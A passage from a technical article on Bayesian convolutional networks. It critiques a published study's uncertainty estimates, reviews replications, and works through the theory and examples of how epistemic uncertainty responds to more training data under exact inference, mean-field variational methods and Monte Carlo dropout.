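Shridhar and colleagues then added noise to the images, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, but the estimate stayed constant to six decimal places. They attribute this to normalizing the softplus outputs within each batch of images. All the images in a batch had the same noise level, so in their view the estimate captures variation within a batch and misses differences between batches.

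If this explanation is right, it undermines the estimate itself. Suppose that the program divides by the total of $G$ numbers from many images, instead of the total of one image's ten class values. The $G$ results $p_g$ add up to 1, and their average aleatoric variance is

$$\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}p_g(1-p_g)=\frac1G-\frac1G\sum_{g=1}^{G}p_g^2$$

With $G=1{,}000$, the first term on the right is 0.001. If all the results are equal, the second term is 0.000001 and the estimate is 0.000999. If half of them are 0.0015 and half are 0.0005, the estimate is 0.00099875. Large changes in the outputs barely change the estimate, which depends almost entirely on the group size. The published values of 0.00099 and 0.00110 would fit groups of about 1,000 and 900 numbers. Shridhar and colleagues do not give this calculation, and the group sizes are inferred from the published values, but it would explain why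 neither the architecture nor the image noise made a difference.

Each output normalized in this way depends on which other images are in the batch, so it is not a class probability. The uncertainty estimate therefore doesn't describe a single image, and the law of total variance no longer splits the uncertainty about that image's label into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

The values remain implausible even if they are treated as ordinary class probabilities. The trace of the total covariance, $1-\sum_c\bar p_c^2$, is at least one minus the probability of the most likely class. For AlexNet, the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to 0.0012, so its average confidence in its top answer would be at least 99.8%, although only 73% of its answers were correct. If the table gives averages over the ten classes instead of traces, the average confidence would still be at least 98.8%.

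### Epistemic uncertainty and accuracy

The revised table is also inconsistent with the claim that epistemic uncertainty falls as accuracy rises. From LeNet-5 to AlexNet, accuracy rises by four points and the epistemic estimate falls by a factor of about 200, but from AlexNet to VGG, accuracy rises by twelve points and the estimate increases more than sixfold.

The fall in epistemic uncertainty from LeNet-5 to AlexNet may not be real either. The LeNet-5 values, 0.0026 on MNIST and 0.0404 on CIFAR-10, are identical to those in the earlier table, which came from softmax. A new output function changes the probabilities, so both values are very unlikely to match to four decimals by chance. Shridhar and colleagues probably kept the old figures. The value of 0.0404 also cannot come from outputs normalized over a group of 1,000 numbers, because aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together could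 then average at most 0.001. If the LeNet-5 figures do come from softmax, the only step in the table that supports the claim compares networks with different output functions.

All the values are averages over the training epochs, which makes the networks even harder to compare. If the epistemic estimate is 0.05 during the first ten epochs and 0.001 during the other ninety, the average is 0.0059, nearly six times the value for the trained network. A network that learns slowly can therefore have a higher average than one that learns quickly, even if both end at the same value, which is the one a user of the network would need.

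### Independent tests

In the bachelor thesis *On the Reliability of the Uncertainty Quantified* (Radboud University), Elshamouty (2021) tested a Bayesian LeNet based on the architecture in the guide. Elshamouty trained one network on 10,000 MNIST images and another on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, reaching training accuracies of 98.9% and 64%. Each test used 1,000 images and 15 weight draws. Of seven expectations about the network's behavior, one held, four held in part and two failed.

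As expected, accuracy fell as image noise increased. The aleatoric estimate mostly rose with the noise, unlike the constant value in the revised table. This supports the idea that softplus normalization caused the constant value, since a similar architecture responded to noise when the estimate was calculated differently. The exception was a CIFAR-10 network whose estimate rose until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.7 and then declined, while accuracy dropped from about 30% to 18%. The epistemic estimate on CIFAR-10 also fell at high noise levels, so the network appeared less uncertain as it made more errors.

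Elshamouty tested the MNIST network on images of letters and CIFAR-10 photographs, neither of which it had seen in training. Epistemic uncertainty should rise for both, but when the weights were redrawn for each image, it was about the same for letters as for digits and only slightly higher for photographs. The aleatoric estimate rose for both and was highest for letters, so the network's lack of knowledge about letters appeared as noise. When it was wrong, it mostly answered "4" or "8".

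When Elshamouty used the same 15 weight draws for every image, the epistemic estimate did rise for letters and photographs. With enough draws, the choice between fresh and fixed draws should not change the average much. With fixed draws, all the images share the same sampling error, so averaging over 1,000 images cannot remove it. Elshamouty judged the expectations from plots of one trained network per data set, which makes it hard to separate such effects from chance. Elshamouty also kept the training set at 10,000 images, and so did not test whether more data helps.

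Other tests have mostly concerned accuracy. In the 2022 conference paper *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification with Uncertainty Estimation*, Bessai-Mechmache, Ghaffar and Laouti trained their own Bayes by Backprop network on two benchmark data sets. They report that it performed comparably to an ordinary network and that its uncertainty correlated with data quality and accuracy. Chan's student report from Columbia University, *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Variational Inference*, reproduces the Bayesian LeNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and discusses possible reasons for discrepancies in the results.

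*Confident Classification using a Hybrid between Deterministic and Probabilistic Convolutional Neural Networks*, a journal article by Bajwa, Khurram and colleagues, compares the fully Bayesian network with an ordinary network and a hybrid on 13 data sets, using a network with five convolutional layers instead of LeNet. The hybrid has ordinary filters and puts distributions only over the weights of its fully connected layers. It was the most accurate of the three overall. The fully Bayesian network took 70 seconds per epoch on MNIST and 129 on CIFAR-10, compared with 15 and 25 for the ordinary one.

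Bajwa and colleagues measure uncertainty by the gap between the two most likely classes, without splitting it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They discard uncertain images and report a large gain in accuracy on the rest. But their published algorithm counts a weight draw as confident only if its prediction also matches the true label. Every image the algorithm keeps is therefore guaranteed to be classified correctly, so the gain is not evidence of good uncertainty estimates unless the program they ran differed from the published algorithm.

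Users of the code that Shridhar and colleagues released have also had trouble with it. The list in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / kumar-shridhar/PyTorch-BayesianCNN issues and pull requests* includes "Cannot reproduce experiment result" and "Missing sum in Epistemic and Aleatoric computation". These titles are users' complaints, not confirmed faults. In a thread about replicating the paper, which the website Lightrun copied, a user posted a training log with a validation accuracy of 57% after 43 epochs. The KL term made up 94% of the training loss. Shridhar replied in April 2020 that multiplying this term by a constant $\beta$ solves the convergence problem:

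$$\text{loss}=-\log p(D\mid w)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

A $\beta$ below 1 lets the network fit the labels more closely, but it also changes the target posterior. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ leaves its minimum in place and gives the loss for a training set in which every image appears $1/\beta$ times. With $\beta=0.1$, 60,000 images count as 600,000. If the curvature stays the same, a weight whose standard deviation would have been 0.1 narrows to about 0.03. The epistemic estimate can therefore fall without any new data, so an experiment that varies the size of the training set has to keep $\beta$ fixed.

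## Why more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty in exact Bayesian inference

Shridhar and colleagues never varied the size of the training set, but there are good mathematical reasons to expect epistemic uncertainty to fall as the training set grows, if the posterior is exact. This is easiest to see in Bayesian linear regression, where epistemic uncertainty has a formula.

### Linear regression

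The model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of $d$ features of the input, plus noise:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,\psi_i(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad w_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s_0^2),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2)$$

After $N$ examples, the exact posterior over the weights is a bell curve with covariance

$$\Sigma_N=\Big(\frac{1}{s_0^2}I+\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(x_n)\psi(x_n)^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

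and the epistemic variance of the prediction at $x$ is $\psi(x)^{\top}\Sigma_N\,\psi(x)$. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1, the sum is close to $N$ times the identity matrix. Every weight then has a variance of $1/(1/s_0^2+N/s^2)$, and the average epistemic variance over inputs is

$$\frac{d}{1/s_0^2+N/s^2}$$

*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) uses this model. It gives the formula for a single input, but the formula holds only on average, because inputs with larger features have larger variances. With ten features and $s_0=s=1$, the average epistemic variance is 10 before any data, 1 after 9 examples, 0.1 after 99 and 0.01 after 999. The noise variance stays at 1. Features in a finite random sample are never exactly uncorrelated, which makes the true average a little higher, about 0.11 after 99 examples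 if the features are normally distributed.

The labels $y_n$ do not appear in $\Sigma_N$. *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) draws a practical conclusion from this: someone choosing which inputs to measure gains nothing by waiting for earlier results, and can plan every measurement in advance. It also means that new data can never raise the variance at any input. Adding an example at $x'$ changes the variance $v(x)$ to

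$$v(x)-\frac{c(x,x')^2}{s^2+v(x')}$$

where $c(x,x')$ is the covariance between the predictions at the two inputs, and the subtracted term cannot be negative. *BAM* (2022) proves the version with one weight. But if someone shuffled the 99 labels at random, the epistemic variance would still be 0.1, so a small value is no sign that the model fits.

### Mutual information falls on average

A classifier has no such formula, and its epistemic uncertainty does depend on the labels. Fellaji and colleagues proved a weaker result for any Bayesian model whose labels are independent given the weights. Take a test image with an unknown label $Y$, and a new training image whose label $Y'$ is not yet known. Averaged over the possible values of $Y'$, adding the new example never increases the mutual information for the test image.

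The proof takes a few lines. Everything below is conditional on the existing training set and the two images. The mutual information before and after the new label is

$$I(Y;w)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid w),\qquad I(Y;w\mid Y')=H(Y\mid Y')-H(Y\mid w,Y')$$

Someone who knew the weights would learn nothing more about $Y$ from $Y'$, so $H(Y\mid w,Y')=H(Y\mid w)$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

$$I(Y;w)-I(Y;w\mid Y')=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Y')=I(Y;Y')\ge 0$$

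The drop in epistemic uncertainty is therefore exactly the information that the new label carries about the test label.

For the crossed seven, suppose again that half of the plausible weights give "7" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1, and that each setting of the weights makes the same prediction for every crossed seven. The mutual information is 0.368. An annotator now labels another crossed seven as "7". By Bayes' rule, the weights that favored "7" now have a total probability of 0.9, so the averaged prediction for "7" rises to 0.82, with an entropy of 0.471. The average entropy of the individual predictions is still 0.325, so the mutual information falls to 0.146. The drop of 0.222 is the information that the label of one crossed seven gives about the label of another.

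Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, proved that average epistemic uncertainty cannot rise with more data under any loss function, so the result covers both the variance and entropy splits. Like Sale and colleagues, they define epistemic uncertainty as the smallest average loss when the weights are unknown minus the smallest average loss when they are known. Another training example cannot raise the first term, because a forecaster can always ignore the example, and the second term does not depend on the training set.

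### A surprising example can raise it

The result concerns an average, and a single example can go the other way. Suppose that someone starts with no idea of a coin's bias, so that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and then sees eight heads in a row. The posterior is the distribution known as Beta(9, 1). A Beta($a$, $b$) distribution has mean $a/(a+b)$ and variance

$$\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2(a+b+1)}$$

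and each head adds 1 to $a$, while each tail adds 1 to $b$. The variance of the probability of heads is the epistemic variance of the next toss.

| Belief about the coin | Epistemic variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1), before the toss | 0.0082 | 0.0422 |
| Beta(10, 1), after a head | 0.0069 | 0.0384 |
| Beta(9, 2), after a tail | 0.0124 | 0.0416 |
| Average, with heads at 90% | 0.0074 | 0.0387 |

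An unexpected tail raises the variance by half. But under the starting belief, a tail has a probability of only 10%, and the average variance after the toss, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is lower than the starting variance, as the theory requires.

The mutual information goes down slightly even after the tail. A tail moves the mean towards one half, where the toss is noisier, and mutual information measures the spread relative to that noise. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) explains that the two measures roughly agree when every draw predicts a bell curve with similar variance, and can diverge otherwise. A more surprising tail raises both. For example, after 18 heads in a row, when the belief is Beta(19, 1), a tail raises the mutual information from 0.0211 to 0.0219.

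The effect can be much larger in a classifier. If a second annotator labels another crossed seven as "1", the two labels cancel out, and the mutual information rises from 0.146 back to 0.368. If the second label is also "7", it falls to 0.021. The predicted probability of the contradictory label is 18%, so the average mutual information after two labels is 0.083.

Fellaji and colleagues first state their principle in a stricter form, in which adding training data never raises epistemic uncertainty at any input. They want this for active learning, so that an image already judged not worth labeling does not become worth labeling later. Exact Bayesian inference can break this rule, and reasonably so, because contradictory evidence should make a forecaster less sure.

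### Whose average it is

The theorem averages over the model's own predicted probabilities for the next label, which may differ from the true ones. If the coin in the table is actually fair, the expected variance rises from 0.0082 to 0.0096 after one toss and keeps rising for a few more. If the tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the variance is 0.0112 after four tosses and does not drop below its starting value until 18.

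Xu and Raginsky explicitly assume that the true weights are drawn from the prior and that the data are then drawn from the model with those weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) likewise warns that mutual information is a meaningful measure only if the prior and the likelihood are well specified.

The posterior must also be exact. Fellaji and colleagues found rising epistemic uncertainty in trained networks and concluded that a poor approximation to the posterior was the only possible cause. The theorem does not support that conclusion. As the fair coin example shows, even an exact posterior can become less certain on real data when the prior is badly off, though a poor approximation may still be the more likely cause of their result.

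The proof also requires $w$ to include everything that links the two labels. In one of Young's experiments, the data come from a Gaussian process, and a hidden switch controls how the function behaves outside the range of the training inputs. As the number of examples grew from 2 to 32, the average mutual information between the switch and a test label outside that range rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because knowing the switch doesn't determine the function. Even given the switch, one label still carries information about the other, so the two entropies don't cancel. An estimate that covered only some of a network's uncertain weights could rise for the same reason.

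### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Fellaji's theorem says nothing about the rate of the fall. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does. As $N$ grows, the posterior approaches a bell curve around the best-fitting weights $\hat w$:

$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal{N}\Big(\hat w,\ \frac1N J^{-1}\Big)$$

The matrix $J$ is the *Fisher information*, which measures how sharply the average loss per example curves upwards as the weights move away from their best values. The prior does not appear because its influence fades as data accumulate. The variance of each weight and the epistemic variance of a prediction are both inversely proportional to $N$. For example, with a uniform prior and 50 heads in 100 tosses, the theorem gives a variance of 0.0025 for the coin's bias, and the exact value is 0.0024.

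According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), Laplace had the idea in the early nineteenth century, Bernstein formulated it in 1911 and von Mises in 1931, and Doob gave the first rigorous proof in 1949.

Xu and Raginsky reach a matching rate for mutual information. Labels on average become less informative about the weights as they accumulate, so the epistemic uncertainty after $n$ examples is at most $1/n$ of the total information that all $n$ labels carry. For smooth models with $d$ weights, this total grows only like $\tfrac d2\log n$, and the epistemic part falls roughly as

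$$I\approx\frac{d}{2n}$$

In the regression example with ten features and 99 examples, this gives 0.051. The exact value at an input with the average variance is $\tfrac12\log 1.1$, or 0.048.

### Where neural networks break its conditions

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* relies on this theorem and lists its conditions: a correct and smooth model, a unique best setting of the weights, and a prior that does not rule out that setting. The paper acknowledges that a correct model and a unique best setting are tenuous assumptions for deep networks. The classical version of the theorem also requires the number of weights to stay fixed as the amount of data grows.

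A network has no unique best setting of its weights. LeNet-5 has six filters in its first layer, and putting them in any of their 720 possible orders leaves the predictions unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it also leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is flat in the direction of this rescaling, so the Fisher information is zero there and the matrix $J$ has no inverse.

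Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, worked out the consequences for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior. If the network has exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs, the posterior concentrates with unlimited data on a set of equally probable points, one for each ordering of the units. If it has spare units, several of them can together replace a single unit, dividing its contribution in any proportion, so the posterior stays spread over a continuous range of weights however much data there is. Rügamer counts this remaining spread as epistemic uncertainty, but all these weights give the same predictions, so the variance of the predictions still vanishes.

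So the width of the weight distributions is a poor test of whether epistemic uncertainty is falling. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules, with a mean-field distribution over only the last layer's weights. When they increased the share of the training data used from 1% to 20%, the average standard deviation of these weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. The networks had learned to rely on features whose output weights were comparatively certain. Because the posterior was an approximation, this result does not show what exact inference would do.

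The number of weights is an equally large problem. LeNet-5 has about 61,000 weights, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The formula $d/2n$ would put the average mutual information on test digits at 0.5 nats, which is higher than for the crossed seven. This shows only that the formula does not apply at this size. *Frequentist Guarantees of Distributed (Non)-Bayesian Inference* (2023) reports that recent versions of the theorem let the number of weights grow with the data, up to about the square root of the number of examples. LeNet-5 would need roughly 3.7 billion images to stay within that limit.

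The proof assumes these conditions, but uncertainty may well fall without them. In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) point to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models without a unique best parameter setting. It predicts that the expected excess loss of Bayesian prediction falls as $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the shape of the loss around its minimum. In ordinary models $\lambda$ is $d/2$, but redundant weights can make it much smaller. Xu and Raginsky show that the excess logarithmic loss equals the mutual information when the data come from the model, so this prediction is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a rate near $1/n$ in large networks.

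The theorem can also hold for a quantity computed from the network even when it fails for the weights. *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports this for the importance of an input variable and tests it on a small network with 50 hidden units per layer.

### Inputs far from the training data

A new label reduces the uncertainty about a test image only if it carries information about that image's label, and it may not. For example, in linear regression with two features and prior and noise variances of 1, the second feature might be zero in every training example. After 99 examples at (1, 0), the epistemic variance is 0.01 at (1, 0) but still 1, its prior value, at (0, 1). More examples of the same kind will never reduce the variance at (0, 1), but they can reduce it at distant points that depend only on the first feature.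 At (10, 0), the variance is also 1 after 99 examples, but it falls to 0.1 after 999, because the examples at (1, 0) provide information about the first feature's weight.

Bounds such as $d/2n$ do not show this, because they average over test inputs from the same source as the training data. *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty* (2023) makes a similar criticism of earlier Bayesian analyses, whose bounds do not depend on the test input and so cannot explain why uncertainty should be lower near the training data.

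Relevant examples may be present in the training set but rare. Young extended the coin-flip construction to a case where a small share $\eta$ of the training examples comes from the region of the test input. The labels there match the hidden bit 90% of the time, so the starting uncertainty is 0.368, as for the crossed seven. If one example in 10,000 is relevant, Young's bound implies that at least a quarter of this uncertainty remains until the training set has about 7,800 examples. The uncertainty then falls towards zero, but the number of examples needed grows as $1/\eta$, so labeling a few crossed sevens would take much less work.

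Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, treat such a change of domain as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the original domain does not remove. They add that the method determines whether estimated uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs.

### Certain of a wrong answer

The posterior can also shrink around a wrong answer. Authors differ over whether the Bernstein–von Mises theorem needs a correct model, mostly because they use it for different purposes. *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* stresses that the posterior narrows whether or not the model is correct. If no setting of the weights matches the true data distribution, the posterior narrows around the setting whose predictions are closest to it in KL divergence. The width of the posterior also describes how far the estimate is likely to be from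 the truth only if the model is correct.

Suppose the true relationship is $y=x^2$ plus noise, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model fits a straight line. The best line is flat, at $y=1/3$. At $x=0$ the true value is 0, so the prediction is wrong by 0.33 however much data the model is trained on. With a noise variance of 1, the epistemic standard deviation at that point is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.01 after 10,000. The error is therefore about 3 standard deviations with 100 examples and 33 with 10,000.

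Haußmann and colleagues count this kind of error as epistemic, but it does not appear in the variance of the predictions. A convolutional network should make smaller errors of this kind than a line, but it has no protection against labels that are consistently wrong. If annotators mark every crossed seven as a "1", the standard likelihood treats those labels as correct, and each new one makes the network's prediction of "1" for a crossed seven more certain.

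## How the approximation changes the response to more data

The theorems above apply to the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for a convolutional network. Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles each get their spread of predictions from a different source, so extra training images affect the spread differently in each method. In Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed dropout rate, extra images can leave the spread almost unchanged.

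### Mean-field weights narrow as images accumulate

Bayes by Backprop maximizes the expected log-likelihood minus a KL penalty. Every new image adds a term to the log-likelihood but nothing to the penalty, so the labels gradually outweigh the prior. The effect on a single weight follows from the formula $\sigma^2=1/(1+c)$, in which $c$ adds up the curvature of the loss over the training images. If each image contributes $h$ on average,

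$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1+Nh}$$

With $h=0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.71 after 100 images, 0.10 after 10,000 and 0.01 after a million. Once $N$ is well above $1/h$, the variance is inversely proportional to $N$, as in the Bernstein–von Mises theorem.

In a classifier the decline may be slower, because $h$ does not stay constant. For two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 50% and about 0.01 for a prediction of 99%. Each image therefore contributes less curvature as the network becomes more confident.

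Mean-field can also narrow where it should not. In the earlier example, a filter has two weights that read equally bright pixels in every training image. With 100 times as many images of the same kind, the standard deviations of its output are:

| | Pixels (1, 1) | Pixels (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, original images | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Exact posterior, 100 times as many | 0.010 | 1.41 |
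| Mean-field, original images | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean-field, 100 times as many | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The extra images give no information about the difference between the two weights, so the exact posterior is as uncertain as before at (1, −1), but the mean-field standard deviation still falls tenfold there. A falling epistemic estimate on unfamiliar images is therefore no evidence that a mean-field network has learned about them. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, cite a recent result that shows the same pattern in Bayesian linear regression, where mean-field overestimates the variance on inputs that resemble the training data and underestimates it in other directions.

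*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, shows that linear dependencies among the inputs stop the exact posterior from contracting, which can make the averaged predictions less accurate when the test data differ from the training data. The same happens in convolutional layers if all the image patches under a filter share such a dependency. Several approximate methods avoid the problem, so an approximation can be more accurate than exact inference on shifted images and still estimate epistemic uncertainty less well.

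### Networks too wide for their data

The KL penalty has a term for every weight, so it grows with the network but not with the data. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved an extreme consequence for fully connected networks with odd activation functions (those whose value changes sign when the input does, such as tanh). As the layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior. The exact posterior does not behave this way.

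A network with one input $x$, one hidden layer of $M$ units and no nonlinearity shows the reason. Its output is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_m a_m x$$

where the factor $1/\sqrt M$ keeps the prior's predictions the same size at every width. To predict with an average slope of $s$, the means of the weights must satisfy $\sum b_m a_m=s\sqrt M$. The KL penalty on those means is half the sum of their squares, which is never less than $\sum b_m a_m$, so the slope costs at least $s\sqrt M$. If the slope that best fits the data is $R$, a small slope $s$ raises the log-likelihood by about $nRs/\sigma^2$ for $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Moving away from zero therefore pays only if

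$$\sqrt M<\frac{nR}{\sigma^2}$$

This leaves out the variances of the weights, but Zhang and Randrianarisoa prove that above this width all the means are exactly zero. With a best slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1, the limit is 2,500 units for 100 examples and 250,000 for 1,000 examples.

Coker and colleagues use a more general argument that covers deep networks. A variational posterior equal to the prior has a KL divergence of zero, so the divergence of the best variational posterior can't exceed its improvement in fit to the labels over the prior. This improvement is at most a constant times the number of examples $N$, whatever the width. In a wider network, the bounded divergence is spread over more weights. In their analysis, the predictions revert to the prior if the width grows faster than $N^{L+1}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For one hidden layer this is $N^2$,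 which matches the limit above.

For a network of fixed width, the epistemic estimate could stay near the prior's level over a range of small training sets and begin to fall only when there are enough images to outweigh the KL penalty. A flat estimate over that range would not mean that the added images were uninformative.

In one experiment, Coker and colleagues trained networks on two points with targets of −1 and 1. With more than about 1,000 units, the networks' average prediction was within roughly 0.01 of zero, the prior's average. On larger real and synthetic data sets, the test error of tanh networks rose with width. The proven bounds are too loose to be very informative about networks of ordinary size, and the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues constructed a data set on which very wide ReLU networks learn, but on the other data sets they tried, wider ReLU networks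 also tended to fit worse.

Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) proved a similar collapse in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, and their result does cover ReLU and the usual classification loss. They divide the output by $M$ instead of $\sqrt M$. Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out that under this scaling the prior itself concentrates on a single function as the network widens. A collapsed network would then have almost no spread between its draws, so its estimated epistemic uncertainty would be low even though it had learned nothing from the data.

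These results all concern fully connected networks. They may help explain why Shridhar and colleagues got better accuracy on CIFAR-10 after halving AlexNet's filters, although nobody has tested that explanation. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) relates the failure of mean-field to the many weight settings that compute the same function, such as reorderings of the units. A posterior spread evenly over 720 equivalent orderings has a KL penalty up to $\log 720$, or 6.6, lower than one concentrated on a single ordering. A mean-field posterior typically has to concentrate on one ordering, so it doesn't get this reduction.

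### Weighting the KL term down

The usual remedy is to multiply the KL term by a number $T$ below 1, which is the $\beta$ that Shridhar recommended to users of the code. Zhang and Randrianarisoa worked out what this does to very wide linear networks with one hidden layer when $T=\tau/M^c$, for constants $\tau$ and $c$ and a fixed training set:

| $c$ | Average prediction | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
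| Below 1/2 | Same as the prior | Same as the prior |
| 1/2 | Can match the exact posterior, for the right $\tau$ | Same as the prior |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Least-squares fit | Same as the prior |
| 1 | Least-squares fit | Can match the exact posterior, for the right $\tau$ |
| Above 1 | Least-squares fit | Zero |

With 10,000 units and $\tau=1$, the average prediction starts to respond to the data at a weight of about 0.01, but the variance starts to respond only at about 0.0001. Between those values, the network fits the training data well while its estimate of epistemic uncertainty stays at its prior value. No choice of $c$ and $\tau$ recovers both the exact average and the exact variance. Tuning $T$ for accuracy, as most people do, therefore does not ensure that the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

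A weight on the KL term can also remove the effect of training-set size altogether. Multiplying the term by $\eta$ changes the width of a weight's distribution to

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1+Nh/\eta}$$

Huix and colleagues found that a very wide network balances fit and penalty only if $\eta$ is proportional to $N/M$. Setting $\eta=\tau N/M$ in the formula makes $N$ cancel, which leaves $\sigma^2=1/(1+Mh/\tau)$. Huix and colleagues also conclude, by a different route, that the posterior from this procedure does not concentrate as observations accumulate, and they advise caution in using it for Bayesian uncertainty.

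A programmer can accidentally make the weight on the KL term grow with the training set. Many training programs average the loss over the images instead of adding it up. If the program then adds a constant $\beta$ times the KL term, the KL term's weight relative to the summed loss is $\eta=\beta N$. With $\beta=0.0001$ and $h=0.01$, a network parameter's standard deviation is 0.10 for both 1,000 and 60,000 images.

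### Dropout at a fixed rate

Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate has no variance parameter that training could shrink. Suppose that a model predicts a number as $zw$, where $w$ is its only weight and $z$ is 0 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise. If the training targets average $\bar y$, the expected squared error, leaving out the noise in the targets, is

$$0.8\,(w-\bar y)^2+0.2\,\bar y^2$$

The last term does not depend on $w$, so training sets $w=\bar y$. At prediction time 80% of the draws give $\bar y$ and 20% give 0, which have a variance of

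$$0.8\times0.2\times\bar y^2=0.16\,\bar y^2$$

If the targets average 10, the standard deviation is 4 after ten examples and still 4 after ten million.

Ian Osband made this objection in a 2016 workshop paper. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) repeats it and attributes the problem to the fixed dropout rate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state it for any network in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that copying every training example many times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because copies do not change an average loss. They admit that this case is somewhat contrived.

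Weight decay makes matters slightly worse. In the variational derivation its strength is proportional to $1/N$, so it shrinks the weight most when data are scarce. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, gives a formula for the best weights in linear regression. For one weight, with prior and noise variances of 1, it reduces to $w=\bar yN/(N+1)$. If $\bar y=1$, the epistemic variances are:

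| Training examples | Exact posterior | Dropout at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.157 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.160 |

The dropout estimate rises as data accumulate, which is the opposite of what an epistemic estimate should do.

Real networks have many units, and this gives training a way to lower the spread. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's calculation and extended it to $K$ units that all do the same job. With a dropout rate of $r$, the variance is

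$$\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}$$

At a dropout rate of 0.2, the variance of the prediction is $0.16\,\bar y^2$ with one unit, $0.024\,\bar y^2$ with ten and $0.0025\,\bar y^2$ with 100. This variance is part of the expected squared error, so training divides the prediction among the units so that the effects of randomly dropping individual units partly cancel.

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the formula with 500 units and 3,200 targets that averaged 10. At a dropout rate of 0.2, it predicts a variance of 0.050. They measured 0.058 when the targets had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. At a rate of 0.5, it predicts 0.199, and they measured 0.214 and 0.249. The dropout rate therefore affected the variance much more than the noise in the data did. They also trained a larger network, whose last layer had a bias (a constant added to the output), on noisy targets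 with a constant average. Training set all the weights to zero and left the bias to produce the output, so the variance fell to zero.

Redundancy answers part of Osband's objection, since a dropout network need not have a large spread. But the formula still doesn't contain $N$. More images can lower the spread indirectly, for instance by leading the network to learn more overlapping features. In a classifier, they can also widen the gap between the scores, so the same noise hardly changes the probabilities. These effects may well make the epistemic curve fall, but it need not fall at the $1/N$ rate of exact inference.

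The dropout rate is usually chosen for accuracy. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 0.1 worked best on CIFAR-10, but that even 0.1 performed badly on ImageNet, where the experimenters used 0.05. In the one-weight model, going from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the variance from $0.09\,\bar y^2$ to $0.048\,\bar y^2$, so a fall in epistemic uncertainty from one data set to another can come from the change in rate rather than from the data.

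### Letting training choose the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect and make the rate a parameter. Gradients cannot pass through a unit that is either on or off, so they replace the switch with a random number between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one end. The KL term for a layer with $K$ inputs is then, up to a constant,

$$\frac{l^2(1-r)}{2}\|M\|^2-K\,H(r),\qquad H(r)=-r\log r-(1-r)\log(1-r)$$

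where $M$ holds the layer's weights and $1/l$ is the prior's standard deviation. The entropy $H(r)$ is largest at $r=0.5$, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5, and it does so more strongly in larger layers. The likelihood pushes the rate towards zero, because dropping units makes the predictions worse, and its push grows with $N$.

In the one-weight model, the best rate satisfies

$$\log\frac{1-r}{r}=\frac{N^2\bar y^2}{2(N+1)}$$

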